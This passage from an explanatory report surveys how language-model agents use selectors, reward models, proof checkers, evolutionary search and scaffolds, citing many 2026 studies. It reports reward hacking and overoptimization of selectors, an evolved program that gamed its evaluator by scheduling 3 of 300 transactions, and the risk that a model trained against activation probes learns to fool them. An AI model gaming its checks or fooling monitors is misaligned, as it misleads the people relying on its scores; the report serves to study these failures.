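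In published samples from older Llama models, voting accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B on competition mathematics stopped improving after about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising. Voting still helped because wrong answers often differ from one another, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. The network was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%.

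Newer measurements show the same gap in much stronger agents. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 five times on each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of long command-line jobs, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the selector. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested agents on banking, consulting and law tasks and reported coverage without a selector. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compared selectors on identical saved pools.

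| Network and task | Samples | One sample | After selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Formal geometry problems | 16 | not given | 38.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2, professional tasks | 8 | 23.0% | no selector | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5, command-line tasks | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |

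These figures let us divide the failures between the network and the selector. GPT-5.5's agent failed 13.5% of the command-line tasks after selection. In 7.9% of tasks, none of the five attempts succeeded, and in 5.6%, the selector chose a failed attempt when a successful one was available. On the geometry problems, the failures split almost evenly, with 31.1% of problems having no right answer in the pool and 30.9% having one that the selector didn't choose. A pool with no right answer doesn't prove that the network can't solve the problem, since a larger pool might contain one.

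*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends separately measuring coverage, the selector's accuracy when a right answer is available, and the accuracy of the returned answer. The selector's accuracy also needs a baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a successful attempt in 94% of the tasks that had one, but random selection would have done so in 90%.

A language model can also judge its own answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared this with voting, using models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 150 school mathematics questions, the judge disagreed with the vote 30, 17 and 8 times. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the judge in only 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of cases. The larger models' judgements came closer to the vote's accuracy mostly because they agreed with it more often. The 20.0% figure is based on few disagreements, and much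 larger models may judge better.

Whether voting or picking the highest-scoring answer works better depends partly on how often the network is right. On geometry problems where only one of the 16 samples was right, picking the highest-scoring answer succeeded 14.8% of the time, while voting succeeded 4.9% of the time. Where three or more samples were right, voting did better by 8 percentage points.

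Drawing more samples does not necessarily make the right answer easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) constructs a case in which the network proposes every candidate equally often, regardless of which is unsound. Drawing more samples then never helps a selector that has no other information. Running the code or checking a formal proof can supply the missing information. Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers, because a wrong program can pass them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such false passes limit how much repeated sampling can help, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

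### When more samples make the answer worse

Best-of-n always improves with more samples when judged by the selector's ranking. Beirami and colleagues show that the selector can rank the returned answer above a fresh sample up to n/(n+1) of the time, or 99% for n = 100. The answer's true quality may still fall as n grows, because a high score can come from a good answer or from a mistake by the selector, and a larger pool contains more chances for both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item.

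Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones, the proxies, to imitate it. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the large model. True reward rose and then fell, following

R = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on as many as 60,000.

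Random error in the proxy would not usually cause such a fall. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would raise the true reward by less than it raised the score, but the true reward would keep rising. The decline therefore suggests either noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce or systematic errors that selection can amplify.

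Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward and pools of up to 8,192 answers. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward the proxy could reach grew in line with √log M, although log M fitted almost as well. Squaring M raises √log M by only 41%, so collecting more preference data improves a selector only slowly.

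In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B on tasks with definite right answers and used a reward model to select among them. They note that reward models are known to favour certain formatting and other surface patterns. To counter this, they trained a second, small network to predict the reward model's activations on typical answers to school mathematics questions. A large prediction error marks an answer as unusual, so the reward model's score for it deserves less trust. The table gives the best accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

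| Selection rule | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Mixed hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Most typical answer | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward minus a penalty for unusual answers | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On the reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward worked best. The network's answers were the same under all three rules, so the selector caused the fall from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model was fairly weak and the tasks were unfamiliar to it, and a better one might stay reliable for longer.

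The number of samples therefore matters to an explanation, as the number of simulations does in tree search. A bad answer chosen from a handful of samples is often a typical error by the network, while one chosen from hundreds may be an answer the network rarely gives, which reached the user because the selector overrated it.

### Asking the selector at every step

Best-of-n uses its selector only after the answers are complete. A controller can also use the selector earlier, to guide revisions or choose which partial answers to extend. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested when this helps. They compared best-of-n with repeated correction and tree search, using CodeLlama-13B to generate database queries and short programs for mathematics problems. They called the selector a *discriminator*.

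The discriminator was replaced with a simulated one to isolate the effect of its accuracy. Its score was computed from the known right answer, then inverted in a set share of cases. Best-of-n improved steadily as accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at 80% accuracy and below, and outperformed them only at about 90%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

The design of the search may explain why it needs such accuracy. The search completes each partial answer several times and gives it the highest score among those completions. At every step, one overrated completion can therefore misdirect the search.

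GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the real discriminators tested. Given a right and a wrong program, it scored the right one higher in about 76% of pairs for database queries and 93.8% for mathematics. The models tested are now old, and the 90% threshold is specific to these tasks and this search method. Search in newer agents should still depend on the discriminator, but the threshold may be different.

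### Selectors built from the network's own activations

The selectors described so far are separate from the network that writes the answers, but Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built one from probes on that network's activations. Their agent uses Gemma-3-12B, a language model from Google, to write long factual answers. Probes flag claims that are probably false, and the controller asks the model to keep, retract or correct each one. The controller samples several responses, takes a majority vote on which action to take, and picks the response that another probe rates most likely to resolve the error. The probes were trained on labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced using web search.

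Selection by probe kept improving up to 256 samples. The researchers also had Gemma grade the same responses from 1 to 10 and selected by those written grades. At 256 samples, selection by probe did better by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about which corrections are good that is missing from its written grades. Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes, although the researchers also checked by hand.

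The full system, which picked the best of 32 samples, reduced false claims by 58%. Leaving out best-of-n made this reduction only slightly smaller. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

In an agent like this, changing the network's activations can change both the answers and their scores, which makes the two effects harder to separate. A researcher can separate them by keeping the text fixed and computing its score from another copy of the network. Prasad and colleagues ran a similar test after training the model to make better corrections. They selected answers using activations from either the original network or the trained one, and the success rates were essentially the same, so training had not disturbed the probes' ranking.

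It is less clear what the probes respond to. The researchers mapped which parts of the text the probes weight most heavily. In successful corrections, these tended to be names and the relations between them, while in a failed correction they were more often punctuation marks. Such maps give only a rough idea of how a probe reaches its score.

### Training the selection into the network

Drawing 100 answers takes about 100 times as much computation as drawing one, so developers also train networks to produce the kind of answer the selector would pick in a single try. Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, trains a network so that its single samples follow the best-of-n distribution as closely as possible. The network learns partly by imitating selected answers and partly by generating new ones, with rewards for those that would rank highly among the original network's samples.

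The method can work in small steps, because taking the best of n samples from a network that already gives best-of-n answers is equivalent to taking the best of n² samples from the original network. Seven perfect rounds of best-of-2 would match best-of-128. The selector's faults also accumulate over the rounds, and Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually leads to over-optimisation.

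If BOND worked perfectly on the earlier example, with the selector that prefers the trait, the new network would show the trait in 63% of single samples. Nobody could then test the selector's role by removing it, since the agent would no longer have one. Researchers might use patching and probes to find how the new network produces the trait, but not to find that a selector's preference made it common. To establish that, they would have to compare the network before and after training, or repeat the training with a different selector. Leela's policy prior similarly learned from the visit counts of a search.

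Prasad and colleagues also used their probes as the reward in training. A network that trains against probes on its own activations might learn to change the activations instead of the answers, so they ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original network, which read the text that the trained network wrote. Even without corrections, the trained network made 10% fewer false claims while making about as many claims overall. They caution that longer training might still teach it to fool the probes.

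## Language models paired with solvers, proof checkers and evolutionary search

A reward model can overrate a bad answer, but when a geometry engine derives a conclusion from the premises, or a proof checker accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the rules people wrote into the program. Some agents therefore use a language model to make guesses and a program to deduce, test or reject. Unlike a best-of-n selector, the program can also return results that change the model's next guess.

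### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves Olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model with a symbolic engine that applies geometric rules and does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. Trinh, Wu and He trained the language model on synthetic theorems and proofs, without human examples (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024).

The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a language model and a deduction engine work together on geometry proofs. The engine derives everything it can from the premises. If the goal isn't among the results, the model proposes an auxiliary point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine starts deducing again from the enlarged figure. This repeats until the engine reaches the goal. The model is necessary because many proofs require new points, which the engine's rules can't add.

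In a triangle ABC, the sides AB and AC are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. The textbook proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. Once someone has thought of D, the rest is mechanical. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

Trinh and colleagues tested different sources of auxiliary points on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

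| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| Engine with AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

The previous best system had solved ten problems, and the average gold medallist 25.9, according to The Decoder. AlphaGeometry's engine alone therefore beat the previous best system. GPT-4, a general language model of the time, added almost nothing when used in place of AlphaGeometry's own language model, which shows that the specialised training mattered.

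The model's contribution depends on the problems. On a larger set of 231 problems, many of them easier, the engine with heuristics solved 213 and AlphaGeometry solved 228. The model thus added about 6 percentage points, compared with 23 on the Olympiad problems.

It also depends on how good the alternative is. Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. This was the earlier system that had solved ten problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists at IMO Geometry* and solved 15. Combined with older deduction methods, it solved 21 on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. It also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

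Better heuristics have since closed the rest of the gap. HAGeo, which has no language model, adds points with useful properties, including midpoints, reflections and intersections of lines and circles. According to *AI for Mathematics*, it performs at gold-medal level. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) explains that HAGeo first runs its engine alone, then tries a fixed number of constructions and reruns the engine on each. HAGeo's engine also handles lines and circles as objects, while AlphaGeometry's language contains only points, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the language model with heuristics.

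For the 14 problems that the engine solves alone, its list of deductions fully explains the solution. For the others, the list explains why the proof works once the new point is in the figure, but not why the model proposed that point. HAGeo's success shows that simple rules can find enough useful points for a gold medal. AlphaGeometry's model may have learned something similar, or it may recognise useful points in some other way. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

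AlphaGeometry2 succeeds AlphaGeometry with a stronger language model, a faster engine, a new search algorithm and a broader language for stating problems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solves 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. The share of these problems that the language can express rose from 66% to 88%, so the old system solved about 82% of the problems it could express and the new one solves about 95%. If the newly expressible problems are no harder than the rest, the broader language alone would have raised the old system's total to about 72%. By this rough estimate, it accounts for more than half of the improvement.

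Chervonyi and colleagues also found that their language models could write full proofs as well as auxiliary constructions. AlphaGeometry's split between language model and deduction engine is therefore a design choice, not a fixed limit of language models. But without the engine, nothing guarantees that each step of a proof is valid.

### Evolving programs

In evolutionary program search, the language model writes or edits programs, and an evaluator runs and scores them. A controller keeps the best programs and puts some of them in later prompts for the model to improve. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) made the method well known.

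This feedback can overcome a limit of best-of-n sampling, which makes an answer at most n times as likely as a single sample does. Suppose a good program needs ten changes to the starting program, and the model makes the next useful change in one proposal out of ten. If the evaluator rewards each change, evolution needs about 100 proposals. A model that had to make all ten changes at once, each with the same probability, would succeed once in ten billion tries. Evolution loses this advantage if the score improves only when all ten changes are in place, because the score then can't guide the search.

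AlphaEvolve's developers removed parts of their system one at a time on two mathematical tasks. Results got worse when they always gave the model the same starting program, left the context out of its prompts, or used only a small model. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) tested how the controller chooses which program to edit next. On a circle-packing task, a weighted choice that favours promising programs did better than choosing at random or always choosing the best one. Rejecting near-copies of existing programs also helped substantially, because the agent then used fewer of its limited evaluations on them.

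Most such comparisons give each method the same number of proposals. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed 64 small programs per run for managing mobile networks. The evolutionary runs began with 16 programs, followed by 12 rounds of four edits. Their programs kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the initial draws.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues that search strategies can use different amounts of computation to make the same number of proposals. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. The paper reanalyses 600 logged runs across five tasks and three search strategies. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets roughly six times as many attempts as evolution. Evolution then beats independent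 sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task.

These results weaken the case that evolution itself accounts for most of the improvement, at least on those five tasks. Evolution could still be useful when independent sampling has stopped improving, as it nearly had in the mobile-network experiment, because six times as many independent attempts may then add little.

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent not only edit a candidate program but also design and run its own experiments on it before submitting it for evaluation. Across two design tasks and three language models, this system produced better programs than an otherwise identical one that couldn't run experiments, including on problem instances the search had not used. The full system also matched the final quality of its competitors with far fewer evaluations, at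 comparable cost. On 12 equation-discovery problems, it recovered the true structure of more equations.

The evaluator is the weak point because it can calculate exactly and still measure the wrong thing. On a transaction-scheduling task in the token comparison, the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of 300 transactions, and the evaluator accepted it. To explain this program, a researcher should start with the evaluator's code, which rewarded leaving out the other 297 transactions.

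An evolutionary run can also record the ancestry of every program it keeps. A researcher can use this record to see which edits raised the score and in what order. Explaining why the model proposed a particular edit requires studying the network and the prompt it received.

### Proof search with Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. A language model can use it while searching for a proof or only afterwards.

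In step-by-step proof search, the network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early Lean prover, trained by OpenAI, that solved high-school competition problems and two problems adapted from the IMO.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. It uses a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's, with unfinished proofs as positions and proof steps as moves. The network suggests which steps to try, since there are far too many to search them all, and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is. Lean takes the place of the game's rules and calculates where each step leads, which the search could not do reliably on its own.

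On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of the problem and trained on them for days before it found a proof. This training changed the network, so a researcher who studied only the original version could miss what it learned from the variants.

When Lean rejects a proof, this doesn't show whether the statement itself is false, so an agent may waste days trying to prove a false statement. To deal with this, later agents have language models judge statements before anyone tries to prove them, as in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

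### Large teams and single prompts in 2026

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that in the first, failed attempts, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the researchers switched to Prove2Me, a platform developed by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University.

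Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements that shows which results depend on which, so agents can see what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes checking faster. It also gives each statement a description in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. Dozens of agents worked through this graph for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens.

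The switch is strong evidence that the scaffold mattered, because the earlier agents had failed to keep track of the project. It wasn't a controlled substitution test, though, because the successful team built on the earlier attempts. Material from those attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

People supplied little of the mathematics directly. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent abandoned its planned argument after another agent showed that one of its claims about modular functions was wrong.

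OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, released in September, involved a much larger team and more human direction. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down even when the motion starts smoothly, and the agents proved that they can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. The researchers gave the groups different versions of the problem, some requiring a proof and others a disproof.

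After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to other groups, including the one that found the proof. The researchers also switched to a further-trained version of the network during the run. Any of these decisions may have been essential, but nobody can say how much each contributed without a run that omits it.

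By contrast, OpenAI's October release contains 722 papers on 372 problems, and a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the papers, according to the company's account in a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Navier–Stokes | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
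| Agents | Dozens | About 10,000 at once | Usually one |
| Work reported | 11 days, 6 billion output tokens | 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute per result |
| Human direction | The goal and occasional priorities | Prompts, moving agents between problems, sharing ideas between groups | Usually one prompt |
| Use of Lean | Throughout | 17 hours of formalisation after the proof | Complete proofs for 42% of problems |

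Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute is between one and 20 million tokens. If so, the Navier–Stokes work used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical October result. So for most of the 372 problems, the mathematical ideas did not depend on an elaborate division of labour between agents. This is the best public evidence that a network can do most of a research-level proof search in its own written reasoning.

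The comparison can't show that the large team was unnecessary for Navier–Stokes, because the problems differ in difficulty and the networks may differ too. The October release also has exceptions. One of its papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

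### What the developers have disclosed

After a single prompt, three hours of compute could go into one long chain of written reasoning, or into several parallel attempts with a selector choosing among them. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that outsiders don't know the procedure. They can't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean checked it afterwards, or whether the model and Lean worked in a loop. These would be different agents and would need different explanations.

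OpenAI has disclosed enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, though Marcus also says the rate is unknown. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, so the 372 it solved or made progress on are about 9% of the total. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the total. These figures don't show how many attempts the agent made at each problem.

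Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. The same ten came with what OpenAI calls reasoning traces, which are summaries of the model's attempts. A summary may leave out the dead ends that a researcher would need to reconstruct how the model reached an idea.

Earlier announcements had similar gaps. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as putting the total token cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, whereas Willison (2026) took the figure to be per problem. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised the arguments.

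In February, OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of ten research questions with no published solutions. The Stack reports that the company's researchers prompted the model while it worked and didn't keep clear records of the transcripts. Even the researchers may be unable to separate the model's ideas from their own in those answers.

### Finding an idea and certifying it

Once a theorem has a complete Lean proof, most of this history is irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. Lean checks the same steps whether they came from one sample, 10,000 agents or a person, so a finished proof is poor evidence of how it was found.

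The Fermat project separates the two tasks especially clearly. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents followed a later, simplified version. They had to find thousands of intermediate arguments, but they already had the main idea. For Navier–Stokes, agents had to find the main idea as well, and according to OpenAI's account, the formalisation came after the discovery. The Lean proof therefore doesn't show how those agents arrived at a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

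Certifying a solution can take more work than producing it. Epoch AI describes an OpenAI model's solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary language. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had formalised. The amount of computation used to certify a solution therefore doesn't measure how hard the idea was to find.

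The two tasks can still overlap. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test hypotheses while working on new results, much as it uses numerical simulations. In such a run, the checker's output affects which ideas Claude keeps, so an explanation of the discovery has to include that output. To measure the checker's effect, a researcher could give the same network a set of problems with and without access to Lean, then compare the ordinary-language proofs it finds.

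A certificate also has to be for the right statement. Soon after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. This check is short because it compares only the statements, not the 13 million lines of proof.

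Even a valid proof of the right statement may not help people understand why the theorem is true. In August, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to prove that a simpler set of fluid equations can break down. They verified the proof in Lean, but Scientific American reports that Buckmaster described the English explanation as barely readable. The two then began working through the steps one at a time. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers if they understood them.

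The agents' written reasoning is a limited record of how they found the proof. Anthropic published excerpts from the Fermat run, but Claude chose most of them, and Anthropic did not verify their mathematical claims. In one excerpt, written about five hours after the agents had completed a major part of the proof, Claude rereads the finished statements to work out which of Barry Mazur's arguments the team had followed. A human reviewer had remarked that it wasn't the usual one. Claude agreed, concluding that the proof used an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper instead of the better-known one from 1978. Lean had accepted every step without anyone needing to identify which argument the proof used.

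## How much of a language agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

To compare models and scaffolds under controlled conditions, researchers run several language models ("model" in this literature means the network) in several scaffolds on the same tasks. They then calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the scaffold. Neither the Fermat project nor OpenAI's October release made such a comparison. Estimates of the scaffold's share from controlled comparisons range from almost nothing to almost everything, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and scaffolds tested.

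### The scaffold's six jobs

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues divide the scaffold's work into six jobs. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and its last test run produced 3,000 lines of output. *Observe* turns this output into text the model can use, perhaps by keeping only the failures. *Build context* assembles the prompt from the goal, earlier observations, tool descriptions and saved notes. The model then proposes a step, such as an edit to a file. *Control* determines whether to retry, delegate part of the work or stop. *Act* applies the edit to the file. *Update memory* saves what later steps will need. *Govern* enforces permissions and budgets, and checks the result before submitting it for scoring.

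In symbols, the first part of each step is

o = Observe(x, μ), c = Context(g, earlier observations, μ), y ~ M(c)

where x is the raw signal from the environment, μ the scaffold's memory, g the goal and y the model's proposal. The model M receives only c, so it can't use anything that the first two jobs leave out. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, had proposed nearly the same six parts a few months earlier.

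Each job can go wrong separately. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, inspected 237 runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a scaffold called Nanobot. In 38 of them, Nanobot built the context incorrectly by shortening the history too early, so the model received a notice in place of a tool result it had never been given. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a fault in updating memory. An agent had cleaned an object in a simulated household, but the scaffold missed this because it checked the wrong key in its records. The agent used all 50 of its allowed turns, whereas the same model without the scaffold finished in 14.

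Most comparisons swap whole scaffolds, which changes all six jobs at once.

### Dividing up the variation in scores

A two-way variance decomposition needs a grid in which every model runs in every scaffold. *MedicalHarness* writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is the difference between a model's average over all scaffolds and the overall average. The scaffold effect is calculated the same way, using a scaffold's average over all models. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pair does than these two effects predict. Each term's share is the sum of its squares over the whole grid divided by the total for all three terms, so the shares sum to 100%.

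A grid small enough to work through comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built three scaffolds that differed on purpose. The minimal one never retries a failed tool call or checks its work. The improved one adds retries and selects relevant history for the prompt. The full one also checks every step and can return to a saved state. Each pair attempted 100 software repair tasks twice, with these average success rates in per cent:

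| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GLM-5.1's average score is almost the same as the overall average, and the full scaffold's is 5.1 points above it. If the two effects just added together, GLM-5.1 would score 63.2 in the full scaffold. It scores 65.5, and the 2.3-point difference is the interaction between model and scaffold. Across all nine model-scaffold pairs, the model accounts for 3% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 88% and the interaction for 9%.

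Suppose researchers replace Kimi K2.6 with a model that scores exactly 30 points lower in every scaffold. Each scaffold still helps each model by as many points as before, but the scaffold's share of the variance falls from 88% to 7%, and the model's rises to 92%. The scaffold's share measures its effect relative to the differences between the models in the grid, so it depends on which models the researchers choose.

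Real data behave in the same way. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks modelled on everyday computer work. Their published averages give these shares:

| Pairs included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models and seven scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without the two weakest models (Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B) | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the weakest scaffold (Nanobot) | 44% | 5% | 51% |

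Each agent attempted each task only once, so the interaction column also contains some chance variation. Leaving out a single scaffold cuts the scaffold's share from 28% to 5%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which decomposes scores from several agent benchmarks, reports similar instability. In its analysis, the scaffold's estimated effect was among those that changed most in relative terms when one combination of benchmark and scaffold was left out at a time.

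When the interaction between model and scaffold is large, models can be ranked only for a given scaffold. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid, switching scaffolds reverses the models' ranking in six of the nine ways to pick two models and two scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues found a bigger reversal on 45 software tasks. In Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31%, but in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 32% and MiniMax solved 63%.

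### Measurements that disagree

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report the smallest scaffold effect, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, with tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution. They ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two scaffolds. One was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, and the other was a similar loop built on structured tool calls.

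The researchers also gave the models separate test questions on the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires, and estimated each model's abilities from the answers. They predicted success from these abilities, the domain and scope of the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in its text. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

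These are shares of the variation that the prediction explains, not of all variation. The comparison also covered a much wider range of models than of scaffolds. The strongest and weakest models in ion identification were more than 5.3 standard units apart in reasoning ability, while the scaffolds were two versions of the same basic loop. We therefore can't infer from the 1.5% how much a scaffold with systematic checks or retrieval would add.

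Ríos-García and colleagues conclude more broadly that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. Another of their experiments, in which agents started with part of the transcript of a successful run, partly supports this. In machine-learning tasks, one or two successful steps were enough to improve results. In domains that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when the transcript included all but the last one or two steps. Better context did not easily make up for weak reasoning in those domains, although a transcript gives a different kind of help from a program that checks each step.

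In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' accuracy and cost on several benchmarks. Most of the scaffolds appear with only one benchmark, so in a naive analysis a scaffold could look good because its benchmark was easy. To avoid this, they first predicted accuracy from price and benchmark alone, which explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

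This method controls for the difficulty of each benchmark, but not for how well a scaffold fits the benchmark its developers built it for. The leaderboard typically pairs a specialist scaffold with one particular general-purpose scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists may be overfitted. The method also controls for price, so the result concerns accuracy at a given cost. Stronger models often cost more, so the price term probably absorbs some of what would otherwise count as the model's effect. The scaffold can matter a great deal to accuracy at a given cost, and in the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

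*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that performance depends more on the model than on the scaffold, though it doesn't control for price. Its analysis adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, and the estimated effects of the models span a range 5.2 times as wide as those of the scaffolds. The analysis has no interaction term, so it can't detect a scaffold that suits only some models.

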